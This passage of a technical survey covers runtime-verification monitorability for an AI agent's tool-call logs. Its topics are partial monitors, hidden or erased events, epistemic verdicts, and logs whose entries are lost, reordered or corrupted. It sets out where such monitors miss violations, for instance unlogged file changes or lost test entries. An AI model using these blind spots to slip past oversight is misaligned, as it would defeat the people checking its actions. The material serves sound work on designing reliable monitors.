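A property can be monitorable even though its monitor may never reach a verdict. For any property P and event c, the requirement that P holds and c never occurs is monitorable, because c could follow any log and make the requirement false. This is true even if no monitor can decide anything about P. For example, G(w → F t) isn't even weakly monitorable, but it becomes monitorable when someone adds "and nothing unlogged ever changes the file". The monitor can then reach a definite verdict only if an unlogged change occurs. If none does, it outputs ? for ever, whether the agent tests all its edits or none of them.

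Ordinary safety properties have a similar limitation. Property D is monitorable, but its monitor never reaches a definite verdict if the agent always follows the rules.

If every event had at least some fixed positive probability at each step, whatever had come before, the monitor would eventually reach a verdict on any monitorable LTL property with probability 1. This is because the monitor has finitely many states, and each reachable state has a path to a definite verdict. Agents don't meet this condition. A well-trained agent may never deploy an untested file, and an agent stuck in a loop may do nothing but edit, so a verdict can remain possible throughout a run without ever being reached.

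A team can set a stricter requirement and accept only violation-complete monitors. It will then learn of every violation, but it can monitor only safety properties. Property D is still allowed, but the retest policy and G ¬x ∧ F d are excluded, even though a monitor can catch some violations of each.

It's often better to rewrite the policy. The retest policy can be split into two requirements:

- G(w → (¬d W t)): after an edit, the agent does not deploy until a test passes, if one ever does.
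- G(w → F t): after every edit, a test eventually passes.

The weak-until half is a safety property, so its monitor reports every untested deployment that follows an edit. The other half, the response property, needs a deadline of k steps. Together, G(w → (¬d W t)) and G(w → F≤k t) form a safety property whose monitor also reports an agent that only edits. However, someone has to choose k, and a test that comes one step late now counts as a violation.

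If the log marks the end of an episode, a monitor that uses a finite-trace logic can also decide any property at that point. This may be too late to help if an edit has already reached users without the test it should have had.

### Partial monitors

Many tools reject non-monitorable properties outright. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, argue that this loses useful verdicts. They propose a monitor with a fourth output, "give up", which it returns when no continuation of the log can lead to a definite verdict.

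The construction starts from the standard three-valued monitor. For each state that outputs ?, an algorithm checks whether any path leads to a state that outputs "true" or "false". If none does, the algorithm changes the state's output to "give up" and leaves the transitions unchanged. The check takes polynomial time in the size of the monitor.

One example is a rover that inspects a nuclear facility. The rule requires radiation to stay low until the rover measures a high or medium level. After a high reading, the rover must eventually move to a decontamination zone. After a medium reading, it must keep returning to inspect the tanks forever. The standard monitor outputs ? in both cases. The new monitor continues after a high reading, because moving to the decontamination zone would make the rule true. It stops after a medium reading, because no further events can settle the rule. For the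 simpler rule that the rover must inspect the first tank again and again, the new monitor stops before reading any events.

A later version, *Towards partial monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2025), also lets the monitor drop individual events. One of its formulas has the form (a ∧ F b) ∨ (c ∧ G F e). If the run starts with a, only b can still change the verdict, so the system can stop sending the monitor any other events.

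Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, supply a theory for monitors of this kind. For any property P they define two approximations:

- The safety completion of P is the smallest safety property that contains P. It consists of all runs without a bad prefix for P.
- The co-safety completion of P is the largest co-safety property contained in P. It consists of all runs that have a good prefix for P.

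The safety completion and the co-safety completion of P are both monitorable. The safety completion keeps every verdict that P is violated, and the co-safety completion keeps every verdict that P is satisfied. A log is bad for P exactly when it is bad for the safety completion. If every continuation of the log lies outside the safety completion, then every continuation lies outside P, because the completion contains P. Conversely, if the log is bad for P, then every run that begins with it has a bad prefix, so none of those runs belongs to the safety completion. A similar argument shows that P and its co-safety completion have the same good prefixes.

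The safety completion of the retest policy is G(w → (¬d W t)), the weak-until half of the split above. A team can therefore monitor this formula instead of the full policy without missing any violation that a monitor for the full policy could report. No log is good for the policy, so its co-safety completion is empty.

Running monitors for both completions side by side yields six possible outputs: "true", "false", plain ?, ? with "false" ruled out, ? with "true" ruled out, and "give up". For example, the safety completion of X p ∨ G F p contains every run, so the safety monitor rules out "false" from the start. The co-safety completion is X p, which depends only on the second event. If that event is p, the combined output becomes "true". If it isn't, the co-safety monitor rules out "true" as well, and the combined output becomes "give up".

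Ciccone and colleagues tested a prototype on more than 100,000 randomly generated formulas. The time to build a monitor grew exponentially with the length of the formula, but the finished monitor took about 0.001 milliseconds to process each event.

Partial monitors address only part of the objection to the standard definition. They detect when a verdict has become impossible, so the operator can shut the monitor down and free its memory. They do not detect when a verdict is still possible but will never come. A monitorable property has no ugly prefix, so a verdict never becomes impossible and the monitor keeps running until it reaches one. If an agent under the retest policy edits forever and never deploys, a partial monitor runs forever, just as a standard one does.

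### How hard it is to decide monitorability

A property is not monitorable exactly when its monitor can reach a state from which no definite verdict is reachable. Once the monitor is built, Chen and colleagues check for such a state in time linear in the monitor's size. Building the monitor is harder, and they give a doubly exponential bound on the memory it takes.

Better methods avoid constructing it in full. If the property is given as a Büchi automaton, deciding monitorability is PSPACE-complete, according to *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010). An algorithm can therefore decide it using memory polynomial in the size of the automaton, and the problem is at least as hard as any other problem solvable in polynomial memory. The result covers automata that may have several moves for the same event, but not deterministic ones.

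The paper claims the same result for LTL formulas, but the LTL case does not appear to be settled. Bollig, writing in 2026, reports only that the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE and that exponential memory is enough for formulas without past operators. The upper bound is what one would expect from translating the formula first, since the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula and the procedure then needs memory polynomial in that larger size. Doubts about a neighbouring problem go back further. The acknowledgement in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (2015) thanks Andreas Bauer for pointing out in 2012 that published PSPACE proofs for LTL liveness were not convincing. (A liveness property is one without bad prefixes, so deciding liveness also means reasoning about every possible log.)

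The gap between the bounds matters little for a single agent policy, because the team does the check only once, before the agent runs, and policies tend to be short. Chen and colleagues ran their evaluation, including all 97 standard patterns, on a laptop with 4 GB of memory.

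## Verdicts when some events are hidden from the monitor

So far, the monitor has observed every event, and only the future has been unknown. A tool-call log also omits some past events. If the log is t d, the run may have begun with t d, t x d, or t x x d, where x is a hidden event. A definite verdict must be correct for every possible beginning.

### Observation functions and indistinguishable runs

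An observation function, obs, maps each finite beginning of a run to the monitor's log at that point. In the deployment example, obs deletes every x and keeps t, w and d, so obs(t x d) = t d. Two beginnings u and u′ are indistinguishable if obs(u) = obs(u′). Bollig works in a slightly richer setting, where several propositions can hold at one step and an observer sees only some of them. An observer who cannot see e cannot distinguish a step where p and e both hold from a step where only p holds.

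A run is consistent with a log ℓ if it has a beginning u with obs(u) = ℓ. Let S be the set of runs that can occur. After the log ℓ, the verdict on a property P is

- true, if every run in S that is consistent with ℓ satisfies P
- false, if every run in S that is consistent with ℓ violates P
- inconclusive (?), otherwise

LTL3 is the special case in which obs deletes nothing and S contains every infinite sequence of events, so the runs consistent with ℓ are the continuations of ℓ. The deployment example differs from LTL3 only in obs, since S still contains every infinite sequence of t, w, x and d.

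Bollig's interpretation of a verdict as what the observer knows also applies to this case. He expresses it in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, using an operator K. Kφ is true at a step of a run if φ is true at that step of every possible run with the same observations so far. In this sense, the observer knows everything that follows from the log and S, even if no program has worked it out.

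Definite verdicts are still always right, because the actual run is one of the runs consistent with its log. They are also still permanent. Any run consistent with a longer log is also consistent with the shorter log that came before it, so new entries can only rule runs out.

The definition covers two unknowns, the hidden past and the open future. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) gives each its own operators. The operator "determines" quantifies over all possible futures. Other operators range over the ways a noisy channel could have altered the events so far, for instance by losing one. The paper proves that the result is the same whether one considers the possible alterations or the possible futures first.

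### Property D when the log omits x

Property D requires a passing test before every deployment, with no w or x in between. Suppose the log is t w d. Hidden changes may have occurred at any point in the run, but none can make it satisfy D, because an x never turns an untested file into a tested one. Every run consistent with the log violates D, so the verdict is "false".

If the log is t d, the run may have begun t d and continued with passing tests forever, which satisfies D, or it may have begun t x d, which violates D. The verdict on the whole run is still ?, as it was under full observation, but the per-event verdict has changed. A monitor that observed every event could confirm that this deployment met its condition, but one that reads only the log can't confirm this for any deployment in any log, because an x may always have come just before it.

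A monitor can compute these verdicts by keeping a list of the situations the run could be in. For D, there are three possible situations: the current file is tested, the current file is untested, or the run has already violated D. The monitor updates every situation on the list after each log entry. It then adds any situation that hidden changes could have produced, so whenever "tested" is on the list, it adds "untested" too.

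| Log entry | start | t | d | w | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible situations | untested | tested, untested | tested, untested, violated | untested, violated | violated |
| Verdict on D | ? | ? | ? | ? | false |
| Did this deployment meet its condition? | | | ? | | no |

The monitor is no longer complete for violations. The run t x d t t t … violates D at its third step, but its log, t d t t t …, is also the log of a run with no hidden changes and no violation, so the verdict stays at ? forever.

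The violations the monitor reports are exactly those of a weaker rule, G(d → (¬w S t)), which ignores x. If the log violates the weaker rule, hidden changes cannot undo the violation. If it doesn't, the run may have contained no hidden changes and may continue with only passing tests, so "false" would be premature. A team can therefore keep the one-bit monitor it wrote for full observation unchanged, as long as everyone treats its "yes" as "?".

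### Other rules under the same log

When every event is visible, the first x shows that G ¬x is violated. When x is erased, every log could come from a run that never contains an x or from one in which an x occurred before the first entry. The verdict is ? after every log, so the property isn't even weakly monitorable. The monitor also can't tell whether an x has occurred so far.

In computer security, a designer may want a secret event to be opaque, meaning that an observer can never know it has occurred. In the deployment example, x is opaque in both directions, because the observer can never know that it has occurred or that it has not. Deciding whether a given system keeps an event opaque is PSPACE-complete, a result Bollig credits to Cassez, Dubreil and Marchand.

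The monitor gives the same verdicts as before on the retest policy, G(w → (¬d U t)), which requires a passing test after every edit and no deployment before that test. Inserting an x doesn't change whether a deployment comes between an edit and the next test.

Hiding x can affect even rules that don't mention x, because some rules depend on counting steps. For example, G(w → X t) requires a test directly after each edit. The log w t looks compliant, but the run may have been w x t. Deadlines are affected too. G(w → F≤3 t) requires a test to pass within three steps of an edit, but the log w d t may come from the run w x x d t, in which the test came four steps after the edit. A monitor can still report some late tests, because hidden events can only add steps. After w d d d, at least three steps have passed without a test, so "false" is certain. If the team rewrites the deadline to count log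 entries instead of steps, the monitor regains its old verdicts but checks a different rule.

### Bollig's definition of monitorability

Bollig defines monitorability for a system, a property and an observer together. The property is monitorable if the system can extend every log it can produce to a finite log that gives a definite verdict. This is the standard definition when the monitor observes every event and the system's behavior is unrestricted.

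In one example, a system has a hidden error e and two visible signals, r for recovery and s for success. The system may idle for any length of time but must eventually enter one of two modes. In recovery mode, e occurs together with r, and r then continues forever. In success mode, only s appears and no error ever occurs. The property is F e, "an error occurs sooner or later". While the system idles, the verdict is ? (inconclusive). The first r changes it to "true", although the observer never sees the error, and the first s changes it to "false". Since r or s can follow any idle period, F e is monitorable.

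These verdicts depend on what S excludes. If any step could carry any combination of e, r and s, observing r would give the monitor no information about e, and it could no more reach a definite verdict on F e than on G ¬x. A monitor can still reach a definite verdict about a hidden event when something visible depends on that event. In the deployment example, nothing visible depends on x, because any event may follow any other.

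Bollig also shows that monitorability in this sense is decidable. The property is an LTL formula φ, and a Büchi automaton describes S. The first four steps below build the monitor, and the last one examines it.

1. Combine the system and φ into one Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs in S. Each state carries a mark for whether the run as a whole satisfies φ. Since the answer may depend on the future, the automaton guesses the mark, and its acceptance condition rules out wrong guesses.
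2. Delete every state from which the automaton would accept no run.
3. Track the set of states the automaton could be in, which Bollig calls the belief set. On each log entry, follow every transition whose event would have produced that entry. If the log erases hidden events, also add every state that hidden events alone can reach.
4. Output "true" if every state in the set has the mark for "satisfies", "false" if every state has the mark for "violates", and ? otherwise.
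5. Treat the possible sets as the nodes of a graph. The property is monitorable exactly if, from every node that a possible log reaches, a possible continuation leads to a node with a definite output.

An automaton with n states has up to 2^n belief sets, so the graph is finite but can be large. One layer of sets is enough for an ordinary LTL property. Bollig's logic also allows properties about knowledge, such as "a knows that b knows". Each level of nesting can add another layer, producing sets of sets, and the computation required generally grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

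### Why "monitorable" understates the loss

D passes Bollig's test because, whatever the log so far, the agent could next edit the file and deploy it, and after w d the verdict is "false". D is therefore monitorable with x hidden, as it was with x visible. But with x hidden, the monitor can no longer return "yes" about any deployment or detect a violation caused only by a hidden change. The definition doesn't capture this loss because, as under full observation, it requires only that some definite verdict remain possible.

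The definition can also rank two logs the wrong way round. Suppose the log records every change to the file but omits some passing tests, perhaps because a server runs them on its own schedule. A deployment looks compliant if the log has a passing test before it and no change between the two. A hidden passing test can only help a deployment comply. The table compares four logs that differ in what they omit.

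| Hidden events | A deployment that looks compliant | Any other deployment | Is D monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | no | yes |
| unlogged changes | ? | no | yes |
| some passing tests | yes | ? | no |
| both | ? | ? | no |

When the log omits tests, D stops being monitorable, because a hidden test might make any deployment compliant and so no log can establish a violation. But this log can certify individual deployments, which is what a release manager usually wants, while the log that omits changes cannot certify any. An investigator looking for proof of a breach would prefer the log that omits changes. For both of them, the choice depends on which per-event verdicts each log supports and whether its monitor reports every violation, not on whether D is monitorable.

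### Blank entries and erased events

A monitor also loses less when hidden events leave blank entries in the log, as they do under synchronous observation. In the deployment example, every blank reveals an x, so the monitor effectively observes every event. It can therefore report every violation of D, and a single blank refutes G ¬x.

A blank is less informative when the log hides several kinds of event. If the log also hides file reads, the verdict on the deployment in t, blank, d is ? because the blank might be a harmless read. The monitor can still certify a deployment that follows a test with no blank between them, so blank entries preserve some "yes" verdicts that erasure removes.

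A hidden event must also occupy a step by itself to leave a blank in the log. Bollig compares two systems that normally show p at every step and may suffer one hidden error. In the first, the error occurs in the same step as a p, so the log is p p p … whether or not the error occurs. In the second, the error takes up its own step, so the monitor can detect it from the empty entry.

Researchers have built monitors for logs that mark where information is missing. *Runtime Verification for Timed Event Streams with Partial Information* (2019) represents a gap by the set of all event streams that could have occurred in it, and computes with that set so that the outputs remain sound. *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions* (2021) considers a proxy that controls what the monitor may see and can replace an event with a set of possible events. The paper gives an algorithm that turns an ordinary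 monitor into a sound one for such logs. Both methods give a definite verdict only if it holds for everything that could have happened. A tool-call log doesn't mark where information is missing, so the monitor has to assume a possible gap between any two entries.

### Silent actions

Some logs show that something hidden happened but not how often, which is less information than a blank for every hidden event but more than no trace at all. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2017) worked out what a monitor can still check in this case in *Monitoring for Silent Actions*. A silent action is a step whose nature the observer doesn't learn, though she may notice that it happened, for instance by hearing a motor run or feeling a casing warm up.

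Their example is a server that receives a request and sends an answer. One version answers directly. Another first copies the request and keeps trying to upload the copy until it succeeds, all in silent steps. A monitor that ignores silent steps observes only a request and an answer in both cases. A monitor that detects them can enforce a rule against answering after a request followed by one or more silent steps, and so reject the server that uploads.

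They then consider a less detailed view, in which a series of silent steps may appear as a single entry meaning "one or more". The rule about the server can still be monitored, because it depends only on whether there was any silent step, but rules that depend on the number of silent steps cannot. For example, suppose one process makes a single silent step before an action a, and another makes two. The rule "a must not come directly after the first silent step" fails for the first process and holds for the second. Both can appear as "one or more silent steps, then a", so no monitor can be right about both.

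Aceto and colleagues identify the largest set of rules a monitor can check reliably when events are blurred in this way. The rules can forbid any silent step at a given point. They can also constrain what happens after a visible action, or after at least one silent step followed by a visible action. Rules can be joined with "and" and can repeat indefinitely, but none can depend on an exact number of silent steps.

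Their logic describes what a system could do at each point, where LTL describes single runs, so the theorem doesn't carry over word for word. The distinction between "at least one" and an exact count does carry over. Here is the run t x x d under three kinds of log:

| Trace left by hidden changes | Log | Did the deployment meet its condition? | "At most one unlogged change, ever" |
|---|---|---|---|
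| one blank for each | t, blank, blank, d | no | false |
| one blank for one or more in a row | t, blank, d | no | ? |
| none | t, d | ? | ? |

For D, a single entry meaning "something changed the file since the last entry" works as well as a full list of changes, because one change after the test breaks the rule. Aceto and colleagues' result assumes that a series of silent steps always leaves at least one mark, which is not true of a log that erases x.

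### Events the monitor cannot tell apart

A monitor may also detect that one of several events happened, but not which one. Ferrando and Malvone extend the LTL3 construction to this case in *Runtime Verification with Imperfect Information through Indistinguishability Relations*. Standard monitors treat a proposition missing from a log entry as false. This is a mistake for a robot with an unreliable sensor, because the proposition may have been true and the sensor may have failed to register it.

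This approach replaces each proposition with two, one for "true" and one for "false", and a log entry may contain neither. Propositions that the monitor cannot tell apart form a group, which counts as true at a step only if all its members are true, and as false only if all are false. Suppose that the monitor cannot tell p from r, the formula is X r ("r holds at the next step"), and the second event contains p but not r. The group then counts as neither true nor false, so the value of X r is undefined.

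When some events are hidden, a formula and its negation can both fail to be true of the same run. Ferrando and Malvone therefore add a third automaton to the usual two, for runs on which the formula is undefined. The resulting monitor has six outputs: "true", "false", "undefined", ? with "false" ruled out, ? with "true" ruled out, and plain ?. Ciccone and colleagues obtained a similar list for partial monitors, but here "undefined" can result from poor visibility even when the property itself is easy to monitor.

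Because the method works through the formula piece by piece, it misses some verdicts that follow from the log. For example, p ∨ ¬p is undefined when the group containing p is mixed, although every run satisfies it. The method can also miss violations of D. A file watcher might record every change but not who made it, so that w and x look alike. After a test, a change and a deployment, the run began either t w d or t x d. Both violate D, so the knowledge-based verdict is "false". Ferrando and Malvone's construction has no "since" operator, so D has to be rewritten using future operators. In their construction, exactly one of w and x is true at the change, so the group is mixed and the monitor doesn't report the violation. An engineer can avoid the problem by replacing the two propositions with a single one, "the file changed".

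Their follow-up, *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024), distinguishes confusion between events from the absence of information, so it doesn't address erased events such as x. It adds active monitors, which determine what information they need to check their formula, and reactive monitors, which can also update their information while the system runs. Ferrando and Malvone use the example of a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste and has to give a warning when it finds a cut. If the rover's camera cannot tell a cut from a rust stain, the monitor has to get that information another way to check the rule about cuts.

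A monitor that can't determine a hidden fact may still know which other observer can. Bollig gives an example with a hidden fact h and two observers. Observer a sees the same signal whether or not h holds, while observer b sees an extra signal exactly when h holds. So a never learns whether h holds, but does know that b knows. Similarly, a tool-call log won't show whether a colleague saved a new version of a file, but someone reading the log may know that the file store's change history would.

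### Seeing less and seeing more

For verdicts on a given run, it is easy to prove that a better view helps a monitor. If any two beginnings that look alike under an observation function obs₁ also look alike under another, obs₂, then an observer with obs₂ sees no more than one with obs₁. For example, erasing x reveals no more than replacing it with a blank.

At a given moment in a run, let R₁ be the set of possible runs consistent with the log under obs₁, and R₂ the set for obs₂. Any run in R₁ has a beginning that looks the same under obs₁ as the actual run so far. That beginning also looks the same under obs₂, so the run is in R₂ too, and R₁ is contained in R₂. If the observer with obs₂ has the verdict "true", every run in R₂ satisfies the property, so every run in R₁ does too, and the observer with obs₁ also has the verdict "true". The argument for "false" is the same.

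Hiding events therefore never helps a monitor reach a definite verdict on a given run, or reach one sooner. A team that logs more events can't lose a verdict, provided the monitor draws the right conclusions from the new entries.

Making x visible turns G ¬x from unmonitorable to monitorable, as expected, but letting the monitor observe more can also make a monitorable property unmonitorable. Suppose that every run begins with a mark, either h = 0 or h = 1.

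- After h = 0, each step is either q or idle, in any order, for ever.
- After h = 1, each step is either q or idle until an r occurs. The r has to come at some point, and every step after it is idle.

The property is G F q, which requires q to occur infinitely often. Every run marked h = 1 violates it, because q never occurs after the r. A run marked h = 0 may satisfy or violate it.

The property is monitorable for an observer who cannot see the mark, because every log has a possible continuation with a definite verdict. As long as no r has appeared, the run may be marked h = 1, so an r could come next and would show that the run violates G F q. Once an r has appeared, the verdict is "false".

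G F q is not monitorable for an observer who sees the mark. After h = 0, she knows that no r will ever come. From then on, q may keep occurring forever or stop for good, and she cannot tell which from any finite log, so the log consisting of this one mark is already ugly.

| Run | Verdicts without sight of the mark | Verdicts with sight of the mark |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | ? for ever | ? for ever |
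| h = 1 | ? until the r, then false | false from the first event |

The proof guarantees that the observer who sees the mark does at least as well on every run, and on runs marked h = 1 she gets her verdict sooner. Yet the property is monitorable only for the observer who doesn't see the mark. On a run marked h = 0, that observer is waiting for an r that cannot come. Adding a field to a log format can likewise make a monitorable policy unmonitorable without making the verdict on any run worse.

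## Which verdicts survive a log with missing, reordered or altered entries

The monitor in the previous section accounts for the events known to be missing from its log. A monitor can instead treat the log it receives as complete. If an entry was lost on the way, the monitor's verdict is correct for the log it received, but the operator needs to know whether it also holds for what actually happened.

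Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, studied this question for monitors that run far from the system they check. Data from the Mars Science Laboratory rover, for example, reaches the ground out of order, and some low-priority messages arrive days late. In their model, the engineer knows what kinds of fault the channel can cause but cannot tell from a log where a fault occurred.

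In this section, we assume the log in the deployment example is meant to record all four kinds of event, including x, perhaps because a file watcher reports outside changes.

### Four alterations

An alteration relates an original log to the log that the monitor receives. Kauffman and colleagues define four.

| Alteration | Effect | Original log | Received log |
|---|---|---|---|
| loss | one entry disappears | t w d | t d |
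| corruption | one entry turns into any other event | t w d | t t d |
| repetition | one entry appears twice in a row | t w d | t w w d |
| reordering | two neighbouring entries change places | t w d | w t d |

A channel may lose, corrupt, repeat or reorder log entries, in combination and any number of times. Corrupting two entries can have the same effect as swapping them, but reordering is common and does less damage than corruption, so it deserves separate treatment. Loss, corruption and repetition together can turn any non-empty log into any other. A log from a channel with no limit on these three faults would give the monitor no information, so useful results depend on ruling out some faults.

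### Immunity and trustworthy verdicts

A property is immune to an alteration if the monitor's verdict on the received log always equals its verdict on the original. The response rule G(w → F t) is immune to all four alterations because its three-valued verdict is always ? (inconclusive), which also means it isn't worth monitoring. Kauffman and colleagues therefore call a property monitorable over an unreliable channel only if it is monitorable over a perfect channel and immune to the channel's faults. They use three-valued verdicts because these faults change presumptive verdicts more easily. If w t arrives as t w, RV-LTL's verdict on the same response rule changes from "presumably true" to "presumably false".

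A verdict is trustworthy if, whenever the monitor gives it on a received log, it would have given the same verdict on the original. A property is immune when all three verdicts are trustworthy, but many properties that are not immune still have one trustworthy verdict. Take F d ("the agent deploys sooner or later") on a channel that only loses entries. If the received log contains a d, so did the original, because the channel never adds entries. "True" is therefore trustworthy, but ? is not, because the channel may have lost the only d.

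If a "false" verdict is trustworthy, every original log that could have led to the received log is bad, so a monitor that checked all of those originals would also output "false".

Kauffman and colleagues prove that a property immune to one alteration of a given kind is immune to any number of them. Suppose k faults turn the original log u₀ into u₁, then u₂, and so on up to uₖ. Each log in this chain is one the system could have produced, so immunity to a single fault means neighbouring logs get the same verdict, and therefore u₀ and uₖ do too. The converse holds because "up to k faults" includes one. The same argument works for a single trustworthy verdict.

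The proof depends on any sequence of events being possible. Suppose instead that every approval leaves two entries in a row, and that only approval entries can go missing. Losing one entry never makes an approved deletion look unapproved, but losing two can. So when some sequences can't occur, a rule may withstand one fault and fail after a second.

### What survives a loss

When the monitor outputs "false", the log it received is a bad prefix. The original log is the received one with the missing entries restored. "False" is therefore trustworthy under loss if restoring missing entries to a bad prefix always leaves it bad. This holds for G ¬x, because restoring entries cannot remove an x. Kauffman and colleagues call a property permissive if a run that violates it still violates it after any finite sequence of events is inserted. Similarly, "true" is trustworthy under loss if restoring missing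 entries to a good prefix always leaves it good, as it does for F d.

If any entry at all may go missing, few verdicts survive:

- If a property has a good or a bad prefix, ? is not trustworthy, because an empty log may be all that remains of that prefix.
- If a property has both a good prefix g and a bad prefix b, neither definite verdict is trustworthy. The received log b may be what remains of g followed by b, which is good. Likewise, the log g may be what remains of b followed by g, which is bad.

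Real channels often lose only some kinds of entry. Kauffman and colleagues give the example of a protocol that guarantees delivery of high-priority messages only, and they suggest that engineers define alterations to fit their own channel. For property D, which requires a passing test before every deployment and no change in between, whether a verdict survives depends on which kind of entry is missing.

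If only changes (w and x) can go missing, the result is the same as when the log omits x. Every alarm is correct, because restoring a change cannot supply a missing test, but the monitor can miss violations, since t w d may arrive as t d. Missing deployments have a similar effect. The remaining alarms are correct, but the monitor cannot report a deployment missing from the log.

Missing tests are worse for anyone who acts on alarms. The run w t d satisfies D so far, but if t is missing from the log, the monitor receives w d and reports a violation that never happened. A "false" verdict is therefore unreliable when tests may be missing, because restoring a test can turn a bad log into one that isn't bad.

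An engineer can check the restoration rule on the monitor itself. When an event is missing from the received log, the monitor stays in its old state instead of moving to the new one. "False" is trustworthy if, for every reachable state and every event that may go missing, any sequence of events that leads to "false" from the old state also leads there from the new one. For D, a missing edit leaves the monitor in "tested" when it should be in "untested". Any sequence that causes a violation from "tested" also causes one from "untested", so the check succeeds. A missing test leaves the monitor in "untested" when it should be in "tested". The check then fails, because a single deployment is a violation from "untested" but not from "tested". Checking one missing entry at a time is enough, because of the result about repeated alterations.

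The rule that no deletion may come before the first approval, (¬delete) W approve, can become true as well as false. It has both good and bad prefixes, so neither verdict survives if every kind of entry may go missing. With narrower losses, one or both survive:

| Entries that may be missing | Is "false" always right? | Is "true" always right? | Example of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads | yes | yes | none |
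| deletions | yes | no | "delete, approve" arrives as "approve": "true" |
| approvals | no | yes | "approve, delete" arrives as "delete": "false" |
| deletions and approvals | no | no | both of the above |

A deletion with no approval in the log proves a breach only if the log could not have lost an approval. The same condition applies to the unapproved export that MonPoly reported in the trial by Kekatos and colleagues.

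### Repetition, reordering and corruption

Repeated entries do the least harm. They don't change the verdict on D or the deletion rule, because a second identical entry directly after the first leaves the monitor in the same state. The same is true of any LTL formula without the "next" operator. Repetition can change the verdict on G(w → X t), which requires a test directly after every edit, because the compliant log w t may arrive as w w t, which violates the rule. It can also change the verdict on a deadline measured in steps, since extra entries can make a test look late.

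These results cover only copies that arrive next to the original entry. If the sender transmits t twice and the second copy is delayed, t w d may arrive as t w t d. The late copy makes the edited file look tested, and the monitor for D misses the violation. This case combines two of the four alterations, a repetition followed by a reordering.

Reordering alone can mislead the monitor for D. If t w d arrives as w t d, the monitor misses a violation, and if w t d arrives as t w d, it reports one that did not occur. The monitor for the deletion rule makes the same errors when an approval and a deletion are swapped. Reordering cannot make the verdict wrong for rules that depend only on which events occur, such as G ¬x and F d, though it may slightly delay a definite verdict. Kauffman and colleagues' theorem on reordering is stated only for rules about the presence or absence of particular events,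 but the same holds for "at most one unlogged change, ever", because swapping entries doesn't change how many there are.

Kauffman and colleagues also used a survey of specifications by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett to check how common such simple rules are in practice. Of the survey's rules about whole runs, 37.2% required that something never happens, always holds, happens at some point, or happens a limited number of times. They classify these rules as immune to repetition and reordering, with a verdict that can be trusted even when entries are lost. Rules about precedence, such as the deletion rule, are immune only to repetition.

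If corruption can change any number of log entries into any others, no verdict of "true" or "false" is trustworthy, unless every run satisfies the property or none does. Corruption can turn the log of a run that satisfies the property into any log of the same length, including one that makes the monitor report a violation, so the monitor may report a violation that never occurred. Likewise, it can turn the log of a violating run into one that makes the monitor report "true". This model is very pessimistic, since it allows a passing test to be logged as a deployment. Verdicts are unaffected if corruption can only change details the rule doesn't refer to, such as a timestamp or a comment.

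### Testing a property for immunity

Kauffman and colleagues give an algorithm that decides immunity from the two deterministic machines inside a three-valued monitor. For each machine it works as follows:

1. From every reachable state, follow a shortest original log that the alteration can affect, then follow the altered version from the same state. The two states reached must be equivalent if the machine is immune.
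2. From each such pair of states, follow every possible next event. The states reached this way must be equivalent too. Merge groups of states that share a member, and continue until nothing new appears.
3. If some group contains both an accepting and a non-accepting state, the machine is not immune. Otherwise it is.

If the monitor checks the deletion rule and the log can lose entries, the original log "approve" leads from "waiting" to "approved", but the empty log leaves the monitor in "waiting". The monitor outputs "true" in one of these states and ? in the other, so the test fails immediately. If entries can be repeated instead, the two logs in each pair lead to the same state, as "approve" and "approve, approve" do, so the test succeeds.

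The algorithm's running time grows nearly linearly with the number of states. It also depends on the number of kinds of event and on the length of the shortest log that the alteration can affect. That length is one entry for loss, corruption and repetition, and two for reordering. A custom alteration that affects only long stretches of the log makes the test exponentially slower. Building the machines usually takes far longer than testing them. Kauffman and colleagues consider this acceptable because a team has to build the monitor anyway and does so before the system runs.

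The test gives a single yes-or-no answer for all three verdicts together, so D fails it for missing edits even though every alarm is correct. Kauffman and colleagues leave to future work a general procedure for deciding which individual verdicts can be trusted under custom alterations, but when entries are lost, the state-by-state check above shows whether "false" can be trusted.

### Monitors that represent gaps

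A monitor can avoid false verdicts if it keeps track of what it has not yet received. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, developed such monitors for distributed systems, whose components send timestamped messages that may arrive late, in any order, or never. The usual approach is to hold messages back until the monitor can sort them, but this delays the report of a violation that the messages already received prove.

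Their monitor starts with a single gap that covers all of time. When a message arrives, the monitor splits the gap at the message's timestamp and records the event there. If it learns that nothing else happened in some interval, it removes that gap. Here is a deployment under D, with an edit that arrives late:

| What the monitor learns | Remaining gaps between times 1 and 5 | Did the deployment meet its condition? |
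|---|---|---|
| a test passed at time 1 | everything after 1 | |
| a deployment took place at time 5 | between 1 and 5 | unknown |
| an edit took place at time 3 | between 1 and 3, between 3 and 5 | unknown |
| nothing happened between 3 and 5 | between 1 and 3 | no |

After the third message, the verdict is still "unknown", because a second test may have passed between 3 and 5. A monitor that ignored gaps would have output "yes" after the second message and then had to withdraw it.

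Basin and colleagues handle gaps with Kleene's three-valued logic, in which "false and unknown" is false, "true or unknown" is true, and the other combinations of "unknown" under "and" and "or" are unknown. Filling a gap never overturns a verdict of true or false. If every message eventually arrives, the monitor eventually reports violations and satisfactions. But like Ferrando and Malvone's method, Kleene's logic evaluates a formula piece by piece, so it can return unknown even when every way of filling the gaps would give the same verdict.

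The specification language also handles clock times and data values. One example policy forbids a customer who has made a transaction above $2,000 from making another for three days. The prototype processed hundreds to thousands of events per second, depending on the policy. Its verdicts depend on the components' timestamps, so an inaccurate clock can still make a test appear to have run after an edit when it ran before, or the reverse.

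In practice, the monitor needs evidence that a gap is empty. Sequence numbers can show that no message from a component is outstanding, but an event may still have gone unreported. If a colleague changes the file and no component reports it, the sequence numbers remain consecutive. A monitor that treated the gap as empty for that reason would wrongly certify the deployment.

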